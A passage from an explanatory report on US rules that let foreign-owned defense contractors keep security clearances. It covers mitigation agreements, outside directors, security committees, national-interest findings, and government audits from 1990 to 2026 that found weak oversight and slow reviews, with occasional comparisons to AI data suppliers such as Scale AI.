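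Under the 2014 rule, DSS looked at where the foreign interest was based, where it mainly did business, and any other country that supplied a substantial part of its revenue. A European company that earned most of its money in China could therefore raise questions about China. DSS also asked for counterintelligence assessments of the contractor and every business in its ownership chain.

White & Case report that since 2015 the agency has focused less on the percentage of foreign ownership and more on control and influence. It now expects companies to disclose details such as an investor's right to send an observer to board meetings, the partners behind a private equity fund, and foreign suppliers. This change is sensible because a small stake can reveal a lot, but it makes the outcome harder to predict.

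The broader review is slow. White & Case found in 2023 that cases involving FOCI generally took more than a year. The firm counts five stages for a company seeking its first clearance, handled by DCSA's headquarters and its field and regional offices. Incomplete paperwork and requests for non-standard terms can lengthen the review. Many of the unreleased models an AI evaluator holds secrets about would be public before such a review ended.

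A company without a clearance gets no access to classified information until its protections are in place, but a company that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates those protections in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk. DCSA's listed steps for putting protections in place also include interim measures, which can apply until the final agreement is ready.

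### If the sale closes before protection is in place

According to the Department of Defense manual, if a foreign purchase closes without an acceptable agreement, the Defense Security Service "will invalidate" the contractor's clearance. This suspends the clearance, so the contractor can't receive new classified material or bid on new classified contracts. The suspension lasts until the company has submitted an acceptable plan and agreed to interim measures, and it can end before the final agreement is in place.

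*Industrial Security*, an archived guidance page from the Defense Security Service (DSS), describes how a contractor could avoid having its clearance invalidated. Before closing, the contractor had to get DSS to approve a commitment letter that accompanied its plan for dealing with the foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A contractor operating under such a letter faced closer scrutiny and could still have its clearance invalidated if it failed to complete the agreement.

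DCSA can let existing work continue under the invalidated clearance if the agency that placed the contract decides that the company still needs access and nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. If it is at risk, DCSA must impose countermeasures or end the clearance. Section 117.11 requires revocation when no security measure can remove the possibility of unauthorized access or of harm to the contracts.

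As a middle step, invalidation lets the government penalize a contractor without halting a weapons program. But an agency that depends on one contractor for a rare skill will be reluctant to cut it off, and a buyer may know that. Invalidation also doesn't reverse the sale, so a foreign buyer could for a time own a company that still has classified files on its premises.

### Purchases by US companies

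A purchase by a US company with no significant foreign ties raises no FOCI question, even if the buyer wants to see the contractor's data. Meta's stake in Scale would not have triggered this kind of review even if every prompt and rubric had been classified. The program also does not cover commercial secrets, but Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* explains that a rule the Defense Department proposed in May 2026 would extend FOCI review beyond classified contracts.

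A cleared contractor must report a change of ownership even when the buyer is a US company, because section 117.8 covers any change of ownership or control. It must also report new senior managers and say whether they have clearances. DCSA then decides whether the parent company needs a clearance too, and if so, the parent's must be at least as high as its subsidiary's. These checks establish whether the buyer can protect classified information, but not whether it competes with the contractor's clients, which separate conflict-of-interest rules cover.

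Even a cleared employee of a US buyer may see a classified document only with a "need-to-know", meaning that their work on a classified contract requires it. That would exclude someone merely curious about a rival's project. But an authorized holder of the information decides who has a need-to-know, and after the sale that holder may work for the buyer.

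## The agreements that keep a foreign owner away from secrets

A contractor that comes under foreign ownership usually keeps its clearance by accepting a mitigation agreement. The US government has five standard ones, from lightest to strictest: the board resolution, the security control agreement, the special security agreement, the proxy agreement and the voting trust. Each lets the foreign owner keep its investment but limits what it can learn about classified work and how far it can direct the company.

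The choice of agreement depends mostly on whether the foreign owner can appoint directors and whether it controls the company, and no fixed ownership percentage determines it. Under the Department of Defense manual, the security agency can reject or change any plan a company proposes, and government agencies with an interest in the company normally get 30 days to object in writing.

### Agreements for minority owners

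A board resolution suits a foreign shareholder with too few votes to put anyone on the board. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of the voting stock and can't appoint a director. The contractor's directors identify the shareholder and its shares, acknowledge the company's security duties, and certify that the shareholder doesn't need classified information, won't get it, and can be effectively kept from it. Under the government-wide directive in the eCFR, they also certify that the company won't give the shareholder a position from which it could influence classified work. Each year they confirm to DCSA that the resolution is still effective.

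The shareholder gives up very little, since it still votes its shares and receives the same information about the business as other shareholders. Like Scale AI's assurances to its clients, the resolution is a company's promise about its own conduct, but DCSA can check and enforce it.

A security control agreement covers a foreign investor that can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, such as a Danish corporation with 25 percent of the votes and a board seat. The investor keeps its votes and its seat. Its representative, called an inside director, can discuss budgets and strategy but can't see classified information. The contractor must also have at least one outside director, a US citizen with a clearance and no earlier ties to the company or the investor. DCSA can ask for more than one if it thinks the risk is high.

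Neither arrangement limits which classified information the contractor itself may see, because foreigners don't control the company. However, Brower and Capito (2025), lawyers who advise companies on these agreements, warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a minority investor's veto over board decisions may call for stricter terms.

### Special security agreements

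A special security agreement suits a foreign company that controls a contractor and wants to help run it. The owner votes its shares and sends inside directors to the board, but they can't be a majority. Outside directors must outnumber inside directors, and under the Defense Department's manual, the security agency can require outside directors to form a majority of the whole board. According to DCSA, the usual board has three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers, and one or two inside directors, so a company that owns every share may hold only two of seven seats.

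Accounts differ on how much power the owner keeps. DCSA describes an owner that retains its "prerogatives of ownership" while outside directors monitor its decisions. The lawyers Brower and Capito write that the owner can't direct the company to take, or not take, most actions. Their description is probably closer to daily practice, because an owner with a minority of the board has to persuade the other directors.

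The owner's firmest rights are vetoes. Brower and Capito explain that the template agreement lets the owner block a merger, reorganization, dissolution or voluntary bankruptcy, as well as the sale or pledge of substantially all the company's assets. The owner has these rights only if it held them before the agreement. It can't, however, make the company build a particular product.

Inside directors get the information they need to take part in business decisions, which would normally cover revenue, costs and staffing. They can't see classified information, and they need government permission to see export-controlled technical data. If a classified program loses money, they may therefore have to vote on its budget without knowing what went wrong.

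### Proxy agreements and voting trusts

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares, but US citizens approved by DCSA, usually three, vote them and sit on the contractor's board. Only these proxy holders may elect the other directors, and the owner has no representative on the board.

Proxy holders run the company independently, but DCSA's terms require the owner's approval for five kinds of decision:

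- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
- pledging or mortgaging its stock or assets
- merging, consolidating or reorganizing
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

These exceptions protect the owner's property but don't let the owner choose the company's products, managers or contracts. Borrowing without collateral isn't on the list, so the proxy holders could presumably do it without asking the owner.

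The owner becomes little more than a beneficiary. It can receive profits, and it will presumably need financial figures for its own accounts. It may also consult the proxy holders where the law and the agreement allow. The contractor must be organized and financed so that it could survive as an independent business. A subsidiary that relies on its parent for loans or an essential component could find this very hard.

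A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares to the approved citizens, called trustees. The trustees have the same powers as proxy holders, so the transfer adds little security, and companies now rarely choose this form.

A wholly foreign-owned contractor can see more secrets under a proxy agreement than under a special security agreement. A proxy agreement removes the owner from the board, so the government treats the foreign control as gone and sets no special limit on the contractor's access. Under a special security agreement, the owner's representatives stay on the board, so access to the most sensitive categories of information requires a further decision.

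| Agreement | When it is used | Who votes the foreign-owned shares | Who sits on the board | What the owner can still decide | Classified information the contractor may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't appoint a director | The owner | The company's ordinary directors | What any small shareholder can | Anything within its clearance |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a seat but not control | The owner | The usual directors, an inside director and at least one outside director | It has a voice on the board and its rights as a minority investor | Anything within its clearance |
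| Special security agreement | The owner has control | The owner, but it can't have a board majority | Usually three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two inside directors | It has a voice in the business and can block a merger, dissolution, bankruptcy, or sale or pledge of nearly all assets | The most sensitive categories only with an extra finding or an exemption |
| Proxy agreement | The owner has control | Proxy holders | Usually three proxy holders and the directors they elect | It can block a merger, dissolution, bankruptcy, pledge, or sale of substantial assets | Anything within its clearance |
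| Voting trust | The owner has control | Trustees, who also hold legal title | Usually three trustees and the directors they elect | The same as under a proxy agreement | Anything within its clearance |

The three agreements for controlling owners expire after five years. DCSA can combine instruments and make an agreement binding on subsidiaries the contractor buys later. An owner can reduce disruption by moving classified work into a small subsidiary and accepting the restrictions only there. Brower and Capito recommend considering this but warn that it may work only if the subsidiary can largely support itself.

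In exceptional cases, a company can see some classified information without any of these agreements. DCSA may grant a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if the company can't or won't accept an agreement and the contracting agency confirms that the company's access is essential. The agency then has to accept the risk that remains.

### Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees

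All these agreements except the board resolution depend on people the owner doesn't control. Section 117.11 of the eCFR requires outside directors, proxy holders and trustees to be US citizens who live in the United States and have clearances as high as the contractor's. New appointees must be "completely disinterested", with no earlier involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the foreign owner, which would have ruled out Alexandr Wang as an outside director of Scale.

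The company or its owner proposes the candidates. DSS's *FOCI Action Plan*, a checklist for companies, calls for a nomination on company letterhead and a completed questionnaire. The agency vets each nominee and approves or rejects them. A company that wants fewer than three people under one of the stricter agreements must explain why fewer can do the work.

*Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards*, a 2018 DSS white paper, set out plans to choose and supervise outside directors and proxy holders more carefully. DSS wanted boards that combined security expertise with business experience, because former security officials might enforce the agreement strictly while the company failed, and business executives might make the company profitable at the expense of its secrets. The agency expected to refuse anyone who already sat on more than three other boards,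 unless there was a good reason. It also planned to require training within 45 days of approval and regular evaluations of each board. Some of these plans may not have been put into practice.

The contractor pays these directors, so its owner could use their pay to reward or punish them. To prevent this, the government's template proxy agreement has fixed each proxy holder's pay for the whole term. According to Brower and Capito, the owner must also notify the government in most cases before removing an outside director, and a director who objects can complain to DCSA that the owner is seeking improper control. The template has let an owner dismiss a proxy holder only for gross negligence or willful misconduct. It lets the remaining proxy holders choose a successor, so the owner's influence over the group shrinks after the first nominations.

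The government can withdraw its approval of a director. In the 2018 paper, DSS said it would do so if the director could no longer do the job effectively, but would first give the director, the company and the owner notice and a chance to respond.

Job security helps directors refuse improper requests, but it also protects directors who are bad at the job. Brower and Capito describe owners who can't fix a struggling subsidiary because they can't instruct its board or easily replace it. This drawback probably makes some foreign buyers offer less for a cleared company.

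These directors also have divided duties. Brower and Capito put US national security first, followed by the interests of the company and its shareholders. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* describes the duty as serving the company's best interests consistent with national security. Under either version, a director has to reject a profitable plan that would expose secrets. Most business decisions don't involve such a conflict, and Brower and Capito advise owners to remind directors that closing a production line, for example, may hurt the subsidiary without harming national security.

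### The Government Security Committee

Contractors under the four stricter agreements must set up a permanent board committee called the Government Security Committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and the company officers on the board who have clearances. The committee leaves out inside directors, who represent the owner, so that it can discuss classified work without them.

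DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a 2021 template, gives this committee responsibility for protecting classified and export-controlled information. The committee keeps the security policies up to date, checks that staff follow them, and makes sure violations are promptly investigated and reported to the government. Its members are expected to attend quarterly meetings.

The committee's main adviser is the facility security officer, the employee who runs the contractor's security program under the committee's authority. Management selects this officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. This is a sensible protection, because a manager who wants to please the owner can't easily replace an officer who keeps saying no. A technology control officer also advises the committee.

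The committee must also prevent harm to classified contracts, so outside directors can oppose moving engineers to civilian projects if the move would damage the contractor's work for the government.

### Plans for networks, buildings and shared services

A rule against giving the owner secrets does little if the two companies share an email server, so DCSA requires detailed plans that fit the contractor's offices, computers and dealings with its parent. It doesn't treat an agreement as final until it has approved the plans it asked for. Because the plans are supplements, the contractor and DCSA can revise them without renegotiating the whole agreement.

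The technology control plan sets out how the contractor will keep employees and visitors who aren't US citizens from seeing information without authorization. Typical measures are distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. If the government has licensed a foreign engineer to see one set of drawings, the plan has to limit that engineer to those drawings.

The electronic communications plan covers networks, email, telephone calls and video meetings. The contractor submits a diagram showing which systems it shares with its parent company and which it protects from the parent. It also describes its firewalls, its email servers, and who can maintain its computers remotely, because an administrator at the parent might be able to open files that no one sent. According to DSS's checklist, the plan is also meant to stop affiliates from using these channels to influence the contractor's business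 in ways that could harm its contracts.

Companies often buy a rival or a supplier to share payroll, purchasing or research, but each shared service gives the parent some knowledge of the contractor or some power over it. A contractor that depends on its parent's payroll system, for example, may find it harder to refuse the parent's other requests. Shared services therefore need their own plan, the affiliated operations plan, which lists the services, products and joint projects that the companies may exchange. DCSA must approve it. Brower and Capito describe two ways to prepare one. A company can negotiate early for the cooperation it needs, or it can sign something close to the government's template, which prohibits most exchanges or requires approval for each one. They nearly always prefer to negotiate early, because asking for relief later is harder.

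The contractor generally can't work at the same address as its foreign parent or an affiliate. If they are close together, the contractor prepares a facilities location plan, and DCSA decides whether the arrangement is acceptable. Visits also need approval. Under a special security agreement, the security committee decides how much notice the parent must give for a routine business visit. DCSA's terms for proxy agreements have no category for routine business visits by the parent, but the committee still decides how much notice a visit requires.

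Each year, the committee's chair sends DCSA a report on how the contractor has carried out the agreement. The report must describe every breach, accidental or deliberate, and what the contractor did to prevent another. It also covers past and upcoming changes in security procedures, senior managers, board members and ownership. DCSA then meets the committee at least once a year to discuss compliance and decide whether any controls need to change.

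This gives the government regular contact with people inside the company who must report problems to it. The government still relies heavily on a committee's account of its own company, and audits since 1990 have found that the government's checks were often weak.

### The national-interest finding

A contractor under a special security agreement may need an additional decision before it can see "proscribed information". The term covers five categories:

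- Top Secret information
- special access programs, which have tighter rules than their classification level alone requires
- sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources and methods
- communications security material, such as the keys for secure radios
- Restricted Data about nuclear weapons and materials

A contractor needs a national interest determination to see information in these categories. This is the government's finding that the contractor's access is consistent with US national security. Many contractors never need one, because most Secret and Confidential information falls outside the categories. The determination doesn't allow the contractor to share the information with its foreign owner.

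DCSA makes the finding for the contractors it supervises, but it needs another agency's agreement for some categories of information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence must agree for sensitive compartmented information, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security material. If one of them refuses, the contractor can't see that agency's information. The contractor can start work on one category while it waits for an answer on another.

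The current rule makes the security agency responsible for this decision, though the contracting agency is asked to justify the access. Under the earlier procedure in the Defense Department's manual, the contracting agency made the decision, and DCSA's page on mitigation agreements still refers to that agency. The change should make decisions more consistent, because one office can compare many companies.

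Agencies that must agree have 30 days to answer. An agency can take longer if it asks for more information within that time and then provides an update every 30 days until it decides. A finding can cover a whole program. A contractor that has a finding for these three categories doesn't need new agreement when it renews a contract on the same terms. The government reconsiders the contractor's access if the foreign ownership changes materially, a new threat emerges, or the contractor's security record is no longer satisfactory.

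Contractors have long disliked the requirement. ISOO, the office that oversees the government's classification system, proposed changes to the directive in 2017 and received seven sets of comments from companies, industry groups and law firms. Most of the comments concerned these findings, and commenters strongly recommended abolishing them. The commenters had a commercial interest in abolition, but their argument has some merit. The government has already examined the owner and the contractor's protections by the time it approves a special security agreement, so a second review may repeat much of the work. However, the finding also gives a veto to the agencies responsible for the most sensitive information.

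Congress removed the requirement for some companies with owners in close allied countries. Section 842 of a 2018 defense law exempts qualifying companies in the National Technology and Industrial Base that operate under special security agreements, according to the preamble to *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020). The base now covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A contractor with a British parent can therefore qualify, while one with a German or Japanese parent generally still needs the finding. The current rule also allows DCSA to waive the finding for particular categories under certain conditions. The exemption doesn't remove the special security agreement, so the British parent still can't see the secrets.

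The Defense Department also can't give a contract involving proscribed information to a company that a foreign government effectively controls, unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate grants a waiver. A proxy agreement or voting trust makes the waiver unnecessary, because the foreign government no longer directs the company.

### One request under two agreements

Suppose a German electronics group buys all the shares of an American company that writes radar software. Most of the company's military work is classified Secret, and one contract is classified Top Secret. The company also sells a simpler version of its software to airports. Germany is a US ally, and the buyer has a clean record.

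The group wants a say in how the company is run, so it proposes a special security agreement. The company gets a seven-member board with three outside directors, two cleared officers and two inside directors from Germany. Because its parent is German, the company also needs a national-interest finding for the Top Secret contract. It wouldn't need the finding under a proxy agreement, but its parent would lose both seats and all its votes.

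A year later, the parent's head of engineering in Munich emails the American research director. The parent is developing a system to detect drones near airports, and the engineer wants data on how well the company's software tells a small drone from a bird. The relevant files hold results from classified military trials, export-controlled details of the algorithm, and ordinary test results from the airport product.

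Under the special security agreement, the research director should send the request to the security officer and the technology control officer before attaching any files. They separate the material and refuse to send the classified results. Owning the company doesn't entitle the parent to those results, and the board can't vote to release them. The national-interest finding doesn't permit their release either, because it covers only the American company's access.

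The company needs permission under US export law to share the details of the algorithm, and it can apply for a license if it wants to cooperate. If it gets one, it may send only what the license covers, and the technology control plan has to prevent the German engineers from getting the rest.

The airport results aren't secret or export-controlled, but the company must still check its affiliated operations plan. If the plan allows joint work on airport products, the research director can send the results through an approved channel. If it doesn't, the company must ask DCSA to approve a change. Meanwhile, the parent's inside directors can tell the board that a joint product would make money for both companies. The outside directors may well agree, but they should object if the project would take engineers away from the radar contracts.

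If the company operates under a proxy agreement instead, the answer on the classified results is the same and the algorithm still needs an export license, but the proxy holders decide whether to cooperate at all. The parent has no directors to argue for the project, and its engineer can't arrange a routine visit to discuss it. The parent may put its proposal to the proxy holders as far as the agreement allows, but they decide whether the work is good for the company and compatible with its government contracts. The parent can't dismiss them for refusing, and if they approve, the exchange must still fit the affiliated operations plan. The parent can veto a merger or a bankruptcy, but that power doesn't let it obtain the files.

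Most of the protection that a proxy agreement adds therefore covers unclassified information and ordinary business decisions. This matters for AI suppliers because little of what they hold is classified. Under the agreement, the German group loses much of what it hoped to gain from the purchase. It can receive the radar company's profits, but it may not be able to use the company's engineers or airport software to build a better product.

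## What audits have found about these agreements, 1990 to 2026

It is hard to establish whether contractors and owners keep to their agreements, and most of the public evidence comes from auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, has reported several times since 1990 on foreign-owned contractors or on the officials who supervise them. The Defense Department's inspector general did so in 2014. These auditors found many problems with how the agreements worked from day to day, but they didn't measure how often owners obtained secrets.

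### Early doubts about special security agreements

The Defense Department approved its first special security agreement in 1984, after a British company rejected both a proxy agreement and a voting trust as too disruptive. By November 1989, 20 contractors had one. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), a statement for the House Armed Services Committee, puts the value of their classified contracts at almost $1.3 billion. Some of these contractors were working on the stealth bomber. GAO analyzed about half of the 20 agreements and interviewed current and former security officials.

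The officials said they knew of no leak of classified data under a special security agreement, but they disagreed about whether the policy was adequate. Officials in the Secretary of Defense's office thought these agreements protected secrets as well as the alternatives did. Most of those interviewed at the military services and at the Defense Investigative Service (DIS), the predecessor of DSS, thought the policy was too weak for the number of agreements and the sensitivity of the work.

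The critics were worried because the foreign owner had a seat on the board and the American directors and employees owed their jobs to that owner. An Army memorandum from 1989 described foreign influence under such an agreement as "not negated, but rather accepted as a risk/hazard" when the Army had no other supplier. The Secretary's office answered that unreasonably strict terms could deprive the United States of foreign technology and investment that its defense industry needed.

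Pressure to keep suppliers also weakened the government's bargaining position. Security officials told GAO that contracting officers disliked ending contracts and often asked for an exception without looking for an American-owned replacement. In one case, the government approved the agreement even though the files showed that several US firms could do the work. In another, the Air Force sponsored a contractor for Top Secret work while several Navy commands had serious doubts. Army and Navy officials said this decision made it harder for them to insist on a proxy agreement. They eventually accepted the special security agreement but limited the contractor to Secret information on their own work.

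### Directors who rarely checked

The most detailed audit of the agreements themselves is GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), the public version of a classified report. By August 1994 the special security agreement, the lighter form, had become the most common. Of 54 contractors, 33 had special security agreements, 15 had proxy agreements and six had voting trusts. GAO examined 13 of these contractors, along with an aerospace company with a one-off arrangement. Of the 13, six had special security agreements, five had proxy agreements, one had a voting trust, and one was moving from a special security agreement to a proxy agreement.

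GAO's staff read board minutes, visitor logs and international telephone bills, and interviewed managers, directors and government inspectors. They chose the firms partly for the sensitivity of their work, so the results can't be generalized to all 54. They did not try to find out whether any owner had obtained secrets.

GAO uses "trustees" to mean outside directors, proxy holders and voting trustees. Trustees at only two of the 14 firms seemed actively involved in both security and management. At six firms, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. Most thought their job was to make sure the company had security policies. They typically attended four meetings a year and were paid between $1,500 and $75,000 annually.

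Most trustees also let the facility security officer approve visits by the owner's technical staff. This officer might be the contractor's general counsel or a secretary, and often couldn't judge what engineers shouldn't discuss. When government officials suggested closer monitoring at two firms, some trustees refused. They said they had held important positions in government and industry and that such detailed supervision wasn't their role.

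The better trustees approved visits themselves, interviewed a sample of the engineers who had met the owner's staff, and attended business meetings more than four times a year. A 1993 survey by DIS and the Defense Intelligence Agency also found that trustees were more successful when they had their own ways of checking on the company than when they relied on its managers. Trustees who learned about the company only from its managers had little chance to use the authority the agreement gave them.

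#### Special security agreements

Owners in GAO's sample who had special security agreements could replace any director for any reason, and none of the six agreements required DIS to approve the change. One owner dismissed two presidents in a row. The first said he lost his job for trying to enforce the agreement. The owner blamed poor business results both times, and the outside directors agreed with the owner. An outsider would find it hard to tell which account was right, so the power to dismiss people matters even when an owner gives a respectable reason for using it.

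At another firm the president overruled a security officer who wanted a new procedure. The officer complained to the outside directors, who imposed the procedure and let the managers believe the directors had thought of it. This is how the system should work, but it depended on an employee willing to go over the president's head.

GAO also noticed that inside directors and company officers might together outvote the outside directors. On the seven-member board that DCSA describes as usual today, two inside directors and two officers could still outvote three outside directors on an ordinary business question. The officers hold security clearances, but they also have careers in a company that the foreign owner controls.

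Twelve of the 33 contractors with special security agreements were working on at least 47 contracts that involved Top Secret or other especially sensitive information. From June 1991, the military services had to make a national-interest finding for each such contract, but GAO located only one. Defense officials said the other 46 contracts either predated the rule or continued earlier work.

#### Proxy agreements and the voting trust

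One of the proxy firms regularly sent its owner the strategic plan and annual budget for review, although the owner was supposed to do little more than collect profits. The owner rejected at least one plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. The owner also used the firm's employees as its representatives when it tried to buy an American aerospace company more than ten times the firm's size.

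At another firm, the three proxy holders met twice a year. Only one of them sat on the board, which hadn't met in person for four years. The parent chose the chief executive, and the proxy holders confirmed the choice after asking about the candidate's background.

Some owners regained through financing the influence that the agreement had taken away. Proxy holders may vote as they like, but they will hesitate to defy a lender who can put the company out of business. The president of one proxy firm told GAO that the company was basically bankrupt. It survived on loans that the parent guaranteed, from banks owned by the parent's home government. Another firm owed its owner more than the firm was worth.

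GAO found apparent conflicts of interest at four of the 14 firms, three of which had proxy agreements. One proxy holder had been a director of a joint venture with the foreign owner and had concealed this from DIS. When DIS found out, it concluded that he was ineligible, but he stayed. He also became the company's part-time chief executive. He received about $272,000 a year for an average of eight days' work a month, compared with a proxy holder's fee of $50,000. During an investigation of possible violations, the proxy holders at this firm refused to let DIS interview employees without company supervision.

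The government had few ways to remove a negligent proxy holder or outside director. DIS wasn't a party to proxy agreements, and most agreements had no terms covering the department's power to dismiss anyone. DIS did sign special security agreements, but it could force out a negligent outside director only by ending the agreement. That would have stripped the company of its clearance and stopped all its classified work. Officials are understandably slow to use such a severe penalty over one director.

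GAO described no failing specific to the one voting trust.

#### A minority owner with vetoes

The aerospace company was 49 percent foreign-owned, the same share of Scale AI that Meta later bought. Its four foreign investors each appointed one director, and the American owners appointed six. Any one foreign director could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget and strategic plan, and any two together could block 11 more.

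GAO judged that these vetoes could, in some cases, give the minority investors more influence than a special security agreement allows a majority owner. DIS objected to any arrangement lighter than a special security agreement, but the Pentagon's policy office accepted a lighter one that put no government-approved directors on the board. Three outsiders sat on a security committee chaired by the company's president. The French state owned part of the contractor, and one of the three outsiders also represented a French state-owned firm in its dealings with the US government.

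By the time GAO published its report, new rules required a security control agreement in such cases.

#### The Pentagon's reply in 1995

The Defense Department accepted most of GAO's report but disputed the finding that trustees at most of the firms had done little. The department preferred to educate and encourage trustees, while GAO wanted binding duties because both agencies had seen trustees reject encouragement. GAO recommended, among other things, that trustees approve visits themselves, inspect each site every year and certify annually that they had no other ties to the company or its owner.

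GAO had the stronger argument, because a trustee who has already refused to do more is unlikely to respond to further advice. Today's rules on directors' independence and removal partly provide what GAO wanted. Its later reports focus on government supervision, so they provide little evidence of whether today's directors check more than their predecessors did.

### What owners learned through ordinary business

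The regulation in force during GAO's 1996 audit allowed visits between a contractor and its owner only for purely commercial products. At all 14 firms, the department had nevertheless approved terms that allowed visits about military and dual-use products. One firm with a special security agreement recorded 236 visits in a year, lasting about seven days on average, while another recorded 44. A proxy firm approved 322 requests for contact in a year, and 94 of those covered any number of contacts over the following three months. At five firms, employees of the foreign owner worked on the premises.

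A defense official said the terms had loosened because, whenever the department relaxed the controls for one company, lawyers for the next cited that agreement as a precedent. Five of the 14 firms used the same lawyer.

Contractors rarely recorded what they discussed with their foreign owners. Most visit reports named the people and the program but not the technical matters discussed, and three firms kept only the forms approving the visits. Most agreements did not control telephone calls. One firm with a special security agreement made more than 550 calls to its owner's country in a single month, and no one could later have determined whether they concerned routine business or classified designs.

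Some of the harm that GAO found involved no breach. The owners of two American companies with special security agreements used export licenses to obtain unclassified technology that the companies relied on to compete. Officers of both companies said they hadn't wanted to share it. One company later bid against its owner for an Army contract and had to compete against its own technology. The agreements were meant to protect classified information, and in these cases they did not protect the companies' commercial secrets from their owners.

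The Pentagon replied that the owners' access complied with the law. GAO didn't dispute this, but argued that frequent contact between engineers raised the risk that secrets would also slip out.

### Foreign ties that officials learned about late

These controls can't work until the government knows that a foreign owner exists. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) examined how DSS learned about foreign owners. GAO visited nine field offices, reviewed the files of 27 contractor facilities and went to eight of those facilities. The sample again wasn't representative.

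Some contractors had reported foreign ties very late or not at all. One waited 21 months to report a subcontract with a foreign company. Another hired a foreign national as its president, and DSS learned of it nine months later, when one of its staff happened to look at the contractor's website. At a third, a foreign national had sat on the board for 15 months, without DSS's knowledge, before GAO's auditors discovered it.

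Safeguards could also be delayed when a contractor reported a foreign takeover promptly. Officials at one contractor said they had told DSS about a takeover, but the company then appeared to keep its access to classified information for at least six months without an agreement. Another went two months without one. DSS suspended neither clearance, although its manual called for suspension. Some field offices told GAO they suspended a clearance as soon as they learned of unprotected foreign ownership, while others rarely did so if the contractor was cooperating. Official policy now largely follows the more lenient practice.

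DSS couldn't tell how common such gaps were because the disclosure form didn't ask when a foreign transaction had happened. DSS headquarters kept a central list of proxy agreements, voting trusts and special security agreements, but records of the other arrangements were on paper at field offices, so it didn't know the total number of contractors operating under agreements. The field staff who had to analyze shareholdings and loans weren't required to have financial or legal training, and many of them said they wanted more.

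The Pentagon rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and partly accepted the eighth. It said that its process was adequate and that GAO hadn't shown any link between collecting more data and protecting classified information. It also said that fewer than 3 percent of about 12,000 cleared companies had any agreement, so most field staff never dealt with one. GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no evidence for its confidence, and warned that DSS would be operating on "blind faith" if nothing changed. GAO also found it unclear how the 3 percent figure could have been calculated, since DSS didn't count all the agreements.

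GAO's case seems stronger, because an agency that doesn't know when a purchase happened can't know how long a foreign owner could have reached secrets without safeguards in place. The Pentagon was right, though, that GAO hadn't traced a leak to a late report, and its percentage later looked about right. The DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of DoD Processes in Support of Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) counted more than 350 companies under agreements and about 13,500 cleared facilities, which comes to roughly 2.6 percent if most companies had one facility.

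DSS changed its practice despite the Pentagon's objections. In 2008 it set up a headquarters division to analyze foreign influence, and it began sending field staff a weekly summary of business deals that might call for an agreement. After a trial in 2009 suggested that companies were underreporting their foreign ties, it started checking the disclosure form of every company entering the program, including those that declared nothing.

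In fiscal 2012, DSS reviewed the forms of more than 1,500 companies. According to the DoD Inspector General, about 9 percent of the companies seeking a clearance had foreign ties that they hadn't reported. DSS caught these before granting a clearance, which is good evidence that independent checks work. Some of these companies may have misunderstood the form, but they would have entered the program with undeclared foreign ties if DSS had relied on self-reporting.

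By April 2018 the government had carried out 13 of the 16 recommendations GAO made in this report and a related one from 2004, according to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018).

### Delays before protection is in place

Finding foreign owners sooner doesn't help much if the agreement takes months to complete. In 1990, DIS's interim measures for controlling a newly bought company were meant to last 120 days. GAO found that DIS had extended some of them to a year or more, and that agencies had awarded new classified contracts in the meantime. DIS officials said that this weakened the department's negotiating position. An owner has little reason to complete an agreement quickly while its new subsidiary is still winning contracts.

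The process later became slower. DSS took an average of 93 days to approve and implement an agreement, according to the Pentagon's 2015 report to Congress, and 204 days according to its 2017 report. Officials told GAO that the agreements had become more complex and that more people had to coordinate their work on them. Some of the added time probably went into better protection, since an agreement now often comes with a detailed plan for separating the two companies' networks.

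The longest documented waits were for national-interest findings on access to the most sensitive information. Policy allowed 30 days for a decision, or 60 if another agency had to agree. In September 2011 about 300 decisions were outstanding, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense gave agencies 60 days to clear them. The DoD Inspector General reported that 179 were still pending a year later, after an average of 458 days.

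Contracting staff sometimes saw no point in replying because the contract was about to expire. The Army did much better than the other services after it made one office responsible for tracking every request and gave its staff checklists and model memos, so the problem was at least partly administrative. A late finding mostly delays work, but it can also be a security problem if the company was already handling the information when the foreign owner bought it.

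Reporting a change of owner could still be slow in 2025. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), industry representatives told auditors that DCSA's computer system accepted only one change at a time from each facility, and that approving a change could take a year. The report also found that DCSA had begun work on a replacement without consulting the people who would use it. DCSA expects to finish the replacement in fiscal 2028.

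### Too few inspectors

Inspections are the government's main check on what contractors and their directors report. In the early 1990s DIS inspected foreign-owned contractors much as it did American-owned ones. Its inspectors looked at how a company stored documents and who held clearances, and paid little attention to the owner. New guidelines in September 1994 told them to examine the owner's role in strategy and its contacts with the company. DIS officials told GAO that this would probably double the length of an inspection. Each inspector already had about 70 facilities to cover.

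The workload has been heavy ever since. In 2005, DSS had about 221 field representatives for more than 11,000 facilities, or one for every 50. In 2018, an average field office had about eight representatives for 470 facilities, or one for every 59. GAO reported that DSS couldn't review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016. Around 630 of the more than 12,000 facilities had agreements because of foreign influence. DSS gave these facilities priority for review, so it probably missed a smaller share of them.

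The most recent figures, from GAO's April 2026 report, also cover all of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities, the great majority of which have no foreign owner. GAO analyzed DCSA's data and held 12 focus groups with 80 DCSA regional staff.

| Fiscal year | Security reviews completed | Field staff | All industrial security staff | Spending (millions) |
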